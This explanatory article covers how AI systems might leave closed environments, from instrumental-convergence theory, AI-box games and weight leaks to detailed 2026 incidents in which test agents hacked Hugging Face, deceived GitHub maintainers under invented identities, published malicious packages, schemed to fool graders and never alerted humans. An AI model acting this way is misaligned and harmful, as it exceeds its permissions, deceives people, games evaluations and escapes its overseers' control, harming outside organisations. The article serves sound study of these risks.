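# How an AI system could move from a closed environment into the economy and society

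## What a closed environment is and why a system might reach beyond it

Developers and companies usually run an artificial intelligence (AI) system inside limits. For example, a laboratory may test it on a computer with no internet connection, a firm may keep it on an internal network, or a shop may let it answer only questions about refunds. Such a system could come to act on markets, institutions and people beyond those limits, either because it crosses them or because people widen its role. Researchers have discussed this possibility since at least the 2000s, mostly as a thought experiment. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that models under test at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, attacked a real company in July 2026, and that observers regard the attack as the first real-world loss of control over an AI system.

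### Models, agents and the limits around them

A model is a program that has learned from examples to turn an input into an output. The phone feature that suggests the next word of a message is a small model. The large language models behind ChatGPT and similar products write essays, computer programs and plans. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, a file of numbers. Anyone with a copy of this file and enough computing power can run the model, and copying the file leaves the original in place. The computing power for a large model, meaning processors and time to run them, is expensive, and somebody has to own, rent or steal it.

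A model on its own only answers prompts, but it can be set up as an AI agent, which takes many steps towards a goal by itself using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment account. An agent booking a holiday looks up flights, compares prices, fills in the form, pays, and checks that the confirmation has arrived. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes the usual construction, in which a person states an objective in ordinary language, the model draws up a plan, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the results so that the model can revise the plan.

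How much an agent can do depends heavily on its permissions, meaning the accounts, data, money and tools that people let it use. People can limit this access, much as a family gives a cleaner the door key but not the combination to the safe. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, draws the same comparison and describes trusting someone as giving them access to things we value. An agent with the login to a company's bank account can do roughly the same damage as a bookkeeper.

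A closed environment is any setting meant to limit what a system can reach. For example, a bank might test a customer-service agent on invented accounts, using a computer with no outside connection. Engineers call such an isolated test computer a sandbox, and Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* describes this kind of confinement as the way AI laboratories insulate tests from the wider internet. An internal company network or a restriction to a single task also counts, but these are looser, because a network has access points for staff and a task restriction may be only a sentence in the agent's instructions.

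A breakout happens when a system crosses a technical boundary that its operators meant to contain it. "Unsanctioned action" is a broader term for anything an agent does that its operators neither asked for nor allowed. For example, an agent that deletes a customer's records without being asked or allowed to has taken an unsanctioned action, even if it stayed inside its environment.

### What actually leaves

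A headline that says an AI has "escaped" can refer to any of three events. The system may move, so that its weights run on a computer outside the operator's control. Copies of it may spread, so that several instances run in different places at once. Or the system may stay where it is but extend its influence through messages, payments and commands that it sends over a network.

Transferring software creates a second copy, so an AI system has moved only if the original stops running. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) points out that software agents can switch bodies or make exact duplicates of themselves, so the survival of any particular instance may not matter much to them. Copying also makes such a system harder to stop, because an operator has to find and shut down every copy instead of one relocated system.

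If only a system's influence has spread, the operator still controls the machine it runs on. In the July 2026 case, the agents reached the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but their weights stayed on OpenAI's own hardware throughout. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) observes that, if all else had failed, somebody could have walked up to the right computers and unplugged them. That option is reassuring but limited, because shutting down a system does not undo what it has already sent out. A payment it made still stands, and a program it placed on someone else's server keeps running.

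An agent can also move only partly. The software around a model, along with the agent's notes and instructions, is small compared with the model's weights. It can run on an outside machine while sending requests to a model on the developer's computers, so whoever runs the model can still cut the agent off.

Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, sorts the possibilities a little differently. By October 2026, AI systems had broken into other people's systems and broken out of confinement, but he still classed full escape and infiltration of an organisation by an AI insider as hypothetical.

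### Why a system might reach outward

The oldest explanation starts from the usefulness of resources. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show certain "drives", including self-protection and the acquisition of resources. By "drives" he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom gave the idea its standard form, instrumental convergence, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same intermediate goals because those goals raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. An agent looking for a cure for a disease and an agent selling shoes would both do better with more money, more computing power and no interruptions.

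Even an agent with a modest final goal may keep seeking resources. Bostrom's example is an agent whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count, and then to check the check. Each check would gain it less, but it would have no natural stopping point as long as it could acquire more resources without giving up anything it values. Bostrom also wrote that agents that can't acquire resources easily may not find the effort worthwhile, and that the same may hold for agents competing with others of similar power. Both qualifications fit present-day agents much better than they fit the lone superintelligence he mainly had in mind.

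In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove this intuition mathematically. They defined the power of a situation as, roughly, how well a perfect planner could do from there on average across many possible goals, and showed that situations with more options tend to have more power. Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room, where it can end up in one of two states. If we randomly assign a different reward to each of the three outcomes, the highest lands inside the room two times out of three. Most possible goals therefore favour entering the room over shutting down, and this majority grows with the number of states in the room.

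Thorstad (2026) raises the main objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He accepts nearly all of this, including that power would help with many goals, but denies that agents will therefore seek it, let alone seek enough to disempower humanity permanently. He notes that money would help him with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Agents have several goals at once, so showing that power is useful to a system is not enough to show that the system will seize it. One also has to show that the system cares so little about its other goals that it would sacrifice them for power.

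Thorstad is equally unpersuaded by the theorem. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless internal states where an agent can do nothing but count sheep and can never leave. Counting options implies that most agents would enter Dreamland and stay. If they would, adding a Dreamland is an easy fix for the danger. If they would not, because a capable agent would see that Dreamland is little different from shutdown, then counting options is not a good guide to behaviour. A particular agent also acts on the goals that training gave it, not on shuffled versions of them.

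This reading of the theorem seems correct but limited, because the theorem describes a space of possible goals and gives little indication of which ones a training process will produce.

[Correction: the sentence just above came out garbled. It should read: "The theorem describes a space of possible goals, and says little about which of them a training process will pick out."]

Tarsney, who sets out to rescue what is true in the older argument, proves that power is a convergent goal in a precise sense, but also that we often can't rank an agent's options by power unless we already know its goals. A printing press and a fishing fleet are both forms of power, and which is greater depends on the goal. The prediction is stronger when absolute or near-absolute power is within reach, so the argument is weakest for the small early acquisitions with which any real scenario would have to begin. Even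 Carlsmith, a proponent, lists this step in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) among his top candidates for places where the abstractions might mislead.

Thorstad's positive evidence is weaker than his logic. He asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible reasons. But a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is poor evidence of what an agent does over thousands of steps in pursuit of a score.

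Training can also explain why a system might reach beyond its environment, without assuming that the system has a general interest in power. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and the procedure adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The grader rewards what it measures, which may differ from what the designers intended. Thorstad himself cites an agent that was rewarded for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another system was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's top, so it learned to stand the red block on end instead. If crossing a boundary is the quickest way to a high score, and the grader does not penalise it, training will favour crossing the boundary.

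Thorstad replies that such examples mostly involve very simple systems and that these errors shrink as systems grow more capable. The July 2026 case is a reason not to rely on this, since the agent ran on some of OpenAI's most advanced models and, according to Scientific American, left its test environment because it pursued a cybersecurity benchmark too aggressively. The case does not show that the agent sought power over people.

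Lastly, people may tell a system to reach outward. A shopkeeper might instruct an agent to find customers and pay suppliers, and a criminal might instruct one to steal. This explanation needs the least theory, because customers buy agents to act in the outside world. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of society-wide risks from AI, classifies harms by whose actions lead to them, whether those actors are unified and whether they act deliberately, so it covers misuse as well as accidents among many interacting systems. Negligence falls between deliberate misuse and accident. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport blames companies that give an agent powerful hacking tools and let it run unwatched for days.

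### From isolated machines to connected agents

Early writing on the subject imagined systems far more powerful than a shop assistant with a payment card. Bostrom's 2012 paper dwells on a superintelligence without serious rivals, which might send self-copying probes across the universe. In a later story of his, retold by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, researchers test a self-improving system in a sandbox and find nothing wrong. They decide to connect it to the internet, and that single decision leads to an economic boom and then, one day, to everyone's death. The system had behaved well in the tests because it could tell that good behaviour would get it deployed.

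Most agents today are connected to the outside world from the start. In the *Agents of Chaos* experiment, each agent had an owner, a sandboxed machine with permanent storage, and accounts on email and the chat service Discord, through which strangers could write to it. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. A sandbox like this limits where programs run, but not whom the agent can talk to. Environments are now closed to different degrees, depending mostly on what the agent has permission to do.

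An AI agent that is already connected to the outside world has less to escape from, but it also faces competitors and bills, and people may notice it. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio links dangerous loss of control to systems that act in the world without humans checking their actions. He acknowledges profound disagreement among AI scientists about how likely such a loss of control is.

### The steps the scenarios share

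However they begin, most accounts of a passage from a closed environment to lasting power run through some version of the same chain:

1. Get outside. The system, its copies or its influence reaches beyond the limits that its operators set.
2. Keep running. It secures computing power and avoids shutdown, perhaps through self-replication, which means starting further copies without human help. An agent that keeps operating outside the control of anyone responsible for it is a rogue agent.
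3. Gain money and standing. It earns, steals or receives funds, and finds a way to hold accounts and make contracts.
4. Gain influence. It pays, persuades, deceives or threatens people, and so acts through them.
5. Become hard to remove. People depend on it or cannot dislodge it. At the far end lies takeover, in which AI systems gain power that people can no longer take back.

80,000 Hours lists hacking, money, persuasion and wider social influence among seven techniques for gaining power, and notes that they could reinforce one another. The post *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a scenario exercise in Washington in which the players unplugged every server, then learned that a very capable system was already hiding on a few computers elsewhere. They largely agreed that the system would find a way to expand. This was the judgement of informed people playing a game, and the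 exercise assumed a superintelligence from the outset.

A chain of steps is also easier to stop than a single event. If each of the five steps had a 50 percent chance of success once the previous one had succeeded, an attempt would complete the chain about 3 percent of the time. This figure is only an illustration, and repeated attempts would raise the odds that one succeeds. A commenter on the 80,000 Hours article adds that slow accumulation leaves time for other AI systems with different goals to emerge and interfere. But a system need not start at the first step. A company that gives an agent a mailbox, a server and a bank account has already taken it well into the third step, and humans could then gradually lose influence without any breakout.

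## How an AI system gets outside

An AI system can leave a closed environment in four ways. It can break through a technical boundary, people can let it out because it persuades them or they sympathise with it, its weights can be stolen, leaked or openly released, or its owner can deliberately connect it to the outside world. A safeguard against one of these often does nothing against the others.

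| Way out | Who must act | What must fail | What the system can then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | The system | The isolation of a machine or network | Send commands and messages from hardware its operator still controls |
| Persuasion or sympathy | A person with access | That person's judgement, and any second check on it | Use whatever that person is able to hand over |
| Departure of the weights | A thief, an insider or the developer | The security of a file, or nothing if the release is deliberate | Run on hardware the developer can't switch off |
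| Connection by the owner | The owner | Nothing | Use every account and tool the owner grants |

### Breaking through the boundary

An AI agent breaks out when one of its commands takes effect somewhere it shouldn't, because the isolating software has a flaw or somebody set it up wrongly. *AI escaped its sandbox*, a post for non-programmers about the July 2026 attack, begins by distinguishing agents from chatbots, because people who know AI only as a chat window find an "escape" hard to picture.

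A flaw in a sandbox does no harm by itself. It may remain for years before a model is capable enough to find it, so a sandbox that contained earlier models may not contain a more capable one.

What a system gains by getting outside depends on what it can then reach, which may be an internal network or the whole internet. Its weights usually stay where they were, as in the Hugging Face case, so the operator can still switch it off if somebody notices in time.

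### Persuading the people in charge

An isolated AI system can still get out if the person guarding it decides to release it. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, was arguing with people who thought they could confine a superhuman system, talk to it through a text channel and refuse to let it out. He proposed a game in which he would play the AI, a doubter would play the gatekeeper, and they would talk in a private chat for at least two hours. Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper $10 for not releasing him. Nathan Russell played in March and David McFadzean played in July, for $20, and both let him out.

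Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules after the second game. The player acting as the AI may not offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out. The gatekeeper must keep talking but may resist by any means, including bad logic and stepping out of character. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can simply say they have provided one, and the cure counts as real within the game. Afterwards, neither player may reveal anything except the result unless both agree.

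Yudkowsky later played three more games, some with thousands of dollars at stake. He won the first and lost the other two, which brought his total to three wins in five games. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he explains that he stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. Others have had less success. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage describes a victory as the AI but advises that gatekeepers should win by default. He had heard of many games, but at first knew of no one besides himself and Yudkowsky who had won as the AI.

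This is thin evidence. The players kept the transcripts secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the winning arguments would work for a real system or depended on the game. A gatekeeper might, for example, have given in so that other people would take the danger seriously, a reason that wouldn't apply to a real AI. The gatekeepers also knew they were talking to a human, so they risked little beyond the stake by releasing him. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

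Some of the weaknesses make escape look harder than it would be for a real system. A human played the AI and had only a few hours, whereas a real system could have months and many people to try to persuade. The rules also exclude routes that would work in reality. *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* describes a game in which the AI player designed tiny robots. The gatekeeper's fictional engineers checked the robots before they were released into the atmosphere, but under Yudkowsky's rules the AI was still in its box.

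The games show that some people who expect to refuse will give in, but they provide no usable estimate of how often. When Tuxedage's gatekeeper was asked later whether he stood by his decision, he said he didn't, and described it as a phase that had lasted quite a while. One such phase in a person who controls a real system might be enough for the system to get out, since regretting the decision later wouldn't bring back a copy that had left. There is now much better evidence about AI's persuasive skill, including the four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

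### Sympathy without a plan

An AI system can persuade people without trying to. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA, a chatbot the company was testing internally, was sentient, meaning able to feel. In the edited conversation he published as *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, he told the model he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. Its reply began with "Absolutely". We can learn little from this answer, because a model trained on human dialogue readily continues from the premise it is given. The psychologist Gary Marcus made much the same point, and AI researchers almost unanimously rejected Lemoine's claim, according to Kahn's *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* (2022).

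Lemoine nevertheless acted on his belief. He told reporters that LaMDA had asked for a lawyer, that he had invited one to his house, and that LaMDA had chosen to retain the lawyer after a conversation, according to *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022). Google's reasons for suspending him included trying to hire a lawyer for the chatbot, leaking confidential information, and approaching members of a congressional committee. It fired him on 22 July 2022, according to *Google Fires Blake Lemoine, Engineer Who Called Its AI Sentient* (Kantrowitz, 2022).

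LaMDA never left Google's computers, but it gained a human advocate and, for a time, a lawyer, with no sign that it had planned to get either. Popular Science's *This is what's going on with Google's AI* cites a New York Times report that hundreds of other Google researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and reached a different conclusion from its advocate. This is reassuring evidence that most people may not be easily convinced, but one convinced person may be enough to breach security if that person can copy the weights or change the system's permissions alone. Requiring two people to approve such a step would help more than choosing strong-minded staff.

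Members of the public can reach the same conviction. In 2025 a man who goes by his middle name, James, came to believe that ChatGPT was alive. Michigan Public (2026) reported that he spent $900 on a computer to free it and hid the project from OpenAI. Gold reports in *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion* that James now describes the episode as a delusion brought on by AI. He wanted to release the system but couldn't, because ChatGPT subscribers don't have its weights.

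### Theft, leaks and open release

Someone who holds a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to weaken its refusals. A thief or an employee can take the weights, or the developer can publish them, without the system doing anything. A system could in principle also copy out its own weights after a breakout, but that would be the full escape that Sourbut still classed as hypothetical in October 2026.

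The best-known leak happened in 2023. That February, Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced a family of language models called LLaMA and offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted the files online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not recall those already on private computers, and hobbyists were soon running the smaller versions on laptops. In July, Meta itself released the next generation, Llama 2, for the public to download.

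The leaked LLaMA was a program for continuing text, and it did nothing until people supplied the hardware, the tools and a purpose. A leaked model today still needs people to supply these, but software for turning a model into an agent is now easy to get. Furze's *Rogue AI* mentions a swarm of open-source agents that took 2,500 personnel records from a government in the Asia-Pacific region.

As of December 2026, the best openly released models come from Chinese developers. They trail the strongest closed models on the market by some months, and the unreleased models inside the leading laboratories by more. Securing a particular set of weights therefore keeps that system contained, but it only briefly delays the open release of models with the same abilities. Someone who steals the weights mostly gets those abilities sooner than they would by waiting for an open model.

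### Connection on purpose

The owner can also connect the system to the outside world, as most owners of agents do. No safeguard has to fail, and the agent starts with advantages that an escaped system would have to find, such as a valid account, a way to pay and a person who vouches for it. Owners tend to keep widening an agent's permissions, more for commercial reasons than technical ones.

The effects can be very ordinary. Furze mentions an Australian who lost a place on a gym's waiting list to somebody else's AI assistant. Owners decide what their assistants may do, and the strangers who bear some of the consequences typically have no say, as in this case. Deliberate connection is in principle the easiest of the four to reverse, because the owner can withdraw access at any time. It is also the least likely to set off an alarm, since the agent is doing what its owner set it up to do.

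### Why a system that only answers questions still acts

Researchers call an AI system an oracle if it has no tools, never leaves its closed environment and only answers questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

Even a perfect box has an opening for the answers, and people build an oracle because they intend to act on those answers. When an engineer builds a bridge that an oracle designed, the oracle has affected the world through the engineer. People could prevent this by never reading the answers, but then they would have no reason to build the oracle. Isolating an oracle more strictly therefore makes it safer but less useful, and the most useful answers are often ones that people follow without being able to check them.

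This influence is dangerous only if something steers the answers in a bad direction. The reference entry *Oracle AI* presents one argument that a system already pursues a goal, since it has to select correct beliefs from many incorrect ones. That seems true but weak, because being correct is a very different goal from getting out.

Self-fulfilling predictions are a better reason for concern, because they require no wish to escape. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes the problem: an oracle built to give the answer most likely to come true may choose a wording that makes it come true. A toy model from Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, puts numbers on the effect. An oracle predicts the profits of invented companies, and investors and customers react to what it publishes:

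actual profit = 0.7 × profit without a prediction + 0.6 × predicted profit

Suppose a company would make a profit of 6 if an oracle made no prediction. If the oracle predicts 6, the prediction is wrong because the company makes 7.8. An oracle scored on accuracy would do best to predict 10.5, because the company would then make exactly 10.5, which is 75 percent more than it would have made without a prediction.

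### Limiting the answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke reply to the oracle argument with two designs. For both, they assume the worst case, in which the oracle has unlimited intelligence, gains most by escaping, and has at least one possible answer that would get it released.

Their "counterfactual" oracle earns points only when nobody reads its answer, so manipulating readers earns it nothing. Most of the time, the operators switch it off with a score of zero and then read what it wrote. Occasionally, at random, a machine hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the prediction against it. The oracle's best policy is therefore to predict what would happen if nobody saw the prediction, which for the company above means predicting 6. In a small experiment with 26 such companies, the oracle's error fell to zero when its answers stayed hidden, but not when the public saw them,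 because publication changed the profits.

The other design, the "low-bandwidth" oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that its operators consider safe, such as yes and no. It may still influence events, for instance by naming a share that investors then bid up, but it can't write a persuasive speech or hide a flaw in a long design.

Both designs have drawbacks. The counterfactual oracle can answer only questions that a machine can later score without being open to manipulation. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, for example, people must test the treatment whenever the oracle's answer stays hidden. Short answers may be unsafe in combination. Even if a five-bit message, which selects one of 32 options, is safe, two such messages together select one of 1,024, which may not be. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the operators to score and shut down one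 oracle before they consult the next.

The reply works for narrow questions with checkable answers. It doesn't cover most of what people now want from AI, such as computer programs, business plans and advice, which are long and open-ended. Reading such output carefully is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. MIT Sloan, the business school, describes a study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group questioned a language model's suggestions on a business case. When they pushed harder, its responses argued more strongly for the original answer, even when that answer was wrong. People can avoid this problem by using checks that don't rely on the system's own account, such as running its program on invented data or asking a second expert who hasn't seen the conversation, but these checks take up some of the time the system was supposed to save.

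## What AI agents did outside their test environments in 2026

The best-documented cases of AI agents acting without permission on people and organizations outside their tests began in security testing. Testers measured how well a model could attack computers by setting it "capture the flag" challenges, in which an agent has to break into a practice machine and bring back a hidden piece of text, the flag. Testers often switch off the filters that stop customers from using a model this way, to measure what it can do without them. Between April and July 2026, agents in several of these tests attacked real companies, websites and people.

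Most of the evidence about the agents' motives comes from their reasoning, the text a model writes before it acts. When an investigator reports that an agent wanted or believed something, this usually means the agent wrote something to that effect. The text can leave things out, so it is better evidence of what an agent was working on than of everything that influenced it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

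In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must retrieve a flag from a program by exploiting one particular flaw in it. The agents were not supposed to have internet access or contact with one another. But they could install software from a shared internal store, and they found weaknesses in it that let them exchange messages and reach the internet. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR estimates that an unreleased research model powered about 95 percent of the agents involved. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol,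 which OpenAI had released to the public.

The agents were trying to pass their test. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw at all, and 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, and an agent with an impossible task could pass only by cheating.

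Within hours, the agents had worked out how to cheat by generating the correct flag for any task. They held back from submitting these flags because the paper describing ExploitGym had led them to expect that a grader would also read the record of each run and reject any flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first night and received full marks. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the grader they expected, and attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how that grader worked.

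On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face access keys exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to read files on the company's servers, and by the afternoon another agent could run its own commands on them. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in. They ran commands on dozens of servers, reached private database records and code, and obtained keys to the company's internal messaging platform.

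OpenAI didn't stop the attack because it didn't know about it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July prompted OpenAI to investigate, and it connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. One of its teams had seen an agent using an earlier message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant that sighting was.

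The agents' cooperation was both impressive and clumsy. One agent took over the notes of an earlier agent that had the same task but less running time left, and then sent out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents that were near the end of their budgets, pressing them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' scores. One agent that still had a large budget hesitated over such a request and then wrote "Sacrifice rational." But agents also blocked one another's work, ignored requests to pause and made confident but wrong predictions about system crashes. METR found it difficult to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

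Many of the agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Some refused to take part, and one hesitated until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), although the group was willing to break into the company itself. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

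METR's counts of agents and messages are more reliable than its findings about motives. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records, most of them far too long for a person to read. They delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that these agents misled them. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour, the AI analysts classified 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as seeking to help their peers. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI's own account puts more weight on the search for solutions, but in both accounts the agents were trying to get a better score.

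### Fake identities in a British government test

From 25 to 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether AI agents could find a flag in a simulated company network. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, so they could go online without breaking out of the test environment. The access let them download tools and made their situation more like a real attacker's. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to invited customers, took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

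In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent searched the code-sharing site GitHub for words connected with the exercise and chose a real but unrelated project. It offered the project a bug fix that hid malicious code. It then wrote under invented names to both of the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, and created a second account to pose as an independent reviewer. When another user warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that the agent then replaced the malware with a new version and claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning, in which it planned to post the false review a few minutes after its own denial so the two would not look coordinated.

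Despite all this, a maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was suspicious ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, but acknowledged that several attempts had failed only because people were vigilant. Its security staff discovered the activity on 28 July, when they noticed data leaving a test machine through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. They shut down every run within an hour of the alert, but the activity had already been going on for about three days.

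The GPT-5.6 Sol agent registered accounts with six internet services, passed four checks meant to block automated users, and put an attack server online, but the server failed for a technical reason. In a separate run, a Mythos 5 agent published the login details of its own GitHub account so that other agents on the same challenge could use it, and later agents used the account.

AISI attributes part of this behavior to its own mistakes. It gave some agents the wrong instructions, which made the challenge look impossible within the intended limits, and it hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But these mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

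### Mistaken targets at a testing company

Several AI companies hire Irregular, a security firm, to test their models. Some of its tests should have been offline, but a configuration error left them connected to the internet. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all compromised outside organisations during tests with the firm, according to *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (Semafor, 2026). Irregular replied, correctly, that this was not a "sandbox escape", since the agents used an open connection. The firm later blamed human oversight in its post-mortem, according to *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* (Johnson, 2026).

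Anthropic has published the most detail. It began its review only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents involving six runs. In each incident, the model's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access.

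In the first incident, the test's fictional target company shared its name with a real website. When Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company in four runs, it attacked the real website, extracted access keys and reached a database with several hundred rows of live customer or business records. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone noticed at the time. OpenAI, as quoted by Willison, described a similar mix-up in one of its own tests with Irregular, in which a model exploited a real website after mistaking it for part of the exercise.

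In another incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour, before the registry's automatic defences removed it. One of them belonged to a security firm that scans new packages for malware. The agent collected the firm's access keys and used them to get further into its systems, though it had not known of the firm when it published the package.

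In the last incident, an unreleased research model couldn't reach its assigned target and scanned roughly 9,000 others on the internet. It broke into one company's application using well-known techniques. It later concluded that the machine was real and unconnected to the challenge, and stopped. This is the only one of the three incidents in which the agent ended the attack itself.

Anthropic could initially reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest incidents dated back to April, so an attack could go undiscovered for about three months even though the developer had a complete record of it.

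In early September, Willison noted the discovery of another message board, on which OpenAI agents had communicated through public wikis. In October, he quoted a New York Times report that Anthropic agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a public form on the US State Department's website. The department did not process them. The agents caused little harm, but they used a government service without any sophisticated hacking.

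### Money, copies and survival

In five of the cases, investigators published enough detail to compare whether the agents sought resources, copies of themselves or survival beyond their task.

| Case | Money or other resources | Copies of itself | Survival beyond the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Access keys and someone else's rented computing space | None reported | No sign; some agents risked or gave up their own runs |
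| AISI | Accounts with outside services | None reported; agents left accounts and notes for others | None reported |
| Opus 4.7 at Irregular | Access keys and data | None | None reported |
| Mythos 5 at Irregular | Access keys; tried to get money for a phone number | None | None reported |
| Research model at Irregular | Access keys | None | None reported; it stopped by itself |

Only one of these agents is known to have looked for money. To publish its package, Mythos 5 needed a registry account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. When it couldn't find a free number, it tried several ways to get money for one. All of them failed, and it stopped trying once it found an email provider that didn't ask for a number. This is instrumental convergence on a very small scale, because the agent had no use for money except as a step towards the flag. An agent with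 a longer and more expensive task would have had more reason to keep trying.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face went further in seeking resources. They took over computing space that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for the attack. In METR's sample of 100 agents that joined the attack, 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or access keys. OpenAI describes agents that stopped considering what would help with their own task and collected access and information because these might be useful to the group. That is closer to the old theory than anything in the other cases, but the group's shared purpose was still to pass the test.

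The evidence suggests that the agents tried to preserve their work rather than themselves. Dozens of Hugging Face agents volunteered for experiments that might crash them, which an agent that valued its own continued operation would be unlikely to do. One group asked a volunteer to accept "permadeath", and the volunteer agreed. But agents also passed notes to successors with larger budgets, and set up programs that would report back to the board after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped running. Similarly, the AISI agent left its login details for others. A project can therefore outlast the agents that began it, even if none of them tries to keep itself running.

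No agent in Anthropic's three incidents copied its own weights to another machine, and OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack mentions no attempt to do so. The agents were already running on powerful hardware that somebody else was paying for, and a copy elsewhere would not have improved their scores. Such tests therefore give little indication of what an agent would do if its task required it to keep running for months.

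### Whether the agents knew their targets were real

The Hugging Face agents are the clearest case of agents recognising that their targets were real, since many of them wrote explicitly that they were attacking another company. Opus 4.7 also came to recognise that its target was real in all four of its runs. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Recognising that the target was real did not make it stop in any of the four runs.

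Mythos 5's behavior is harder to interpret. During the Irregular test, it wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real, but then concluded that the internet wasn't real. One reason it gave was that the systems around it showed the year 2026, which it took as a sign that somebody had staged them. In the AISI test, the same model concluded that the year probably was 2026 and that GitHub was "genuinely real", according to iTnews. But it seems to have concluded that the two developers it was deceiving were part of the test. In both tests, the model continued despite good evidence that it was acting on the outside world.

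There are at least two possible explanations for this. Models encounter many artificial environments in training and testing, and security tests often include realistic details, so a model that assumes a convincing website is simulated will often be correct. Alternatively, pressure to finish the task may bias the model's reasoning towards whichever conclusion allows it to continue. The published reasoning is consistent with both explanations, and AISI has described its own evidence on the question as mixed.

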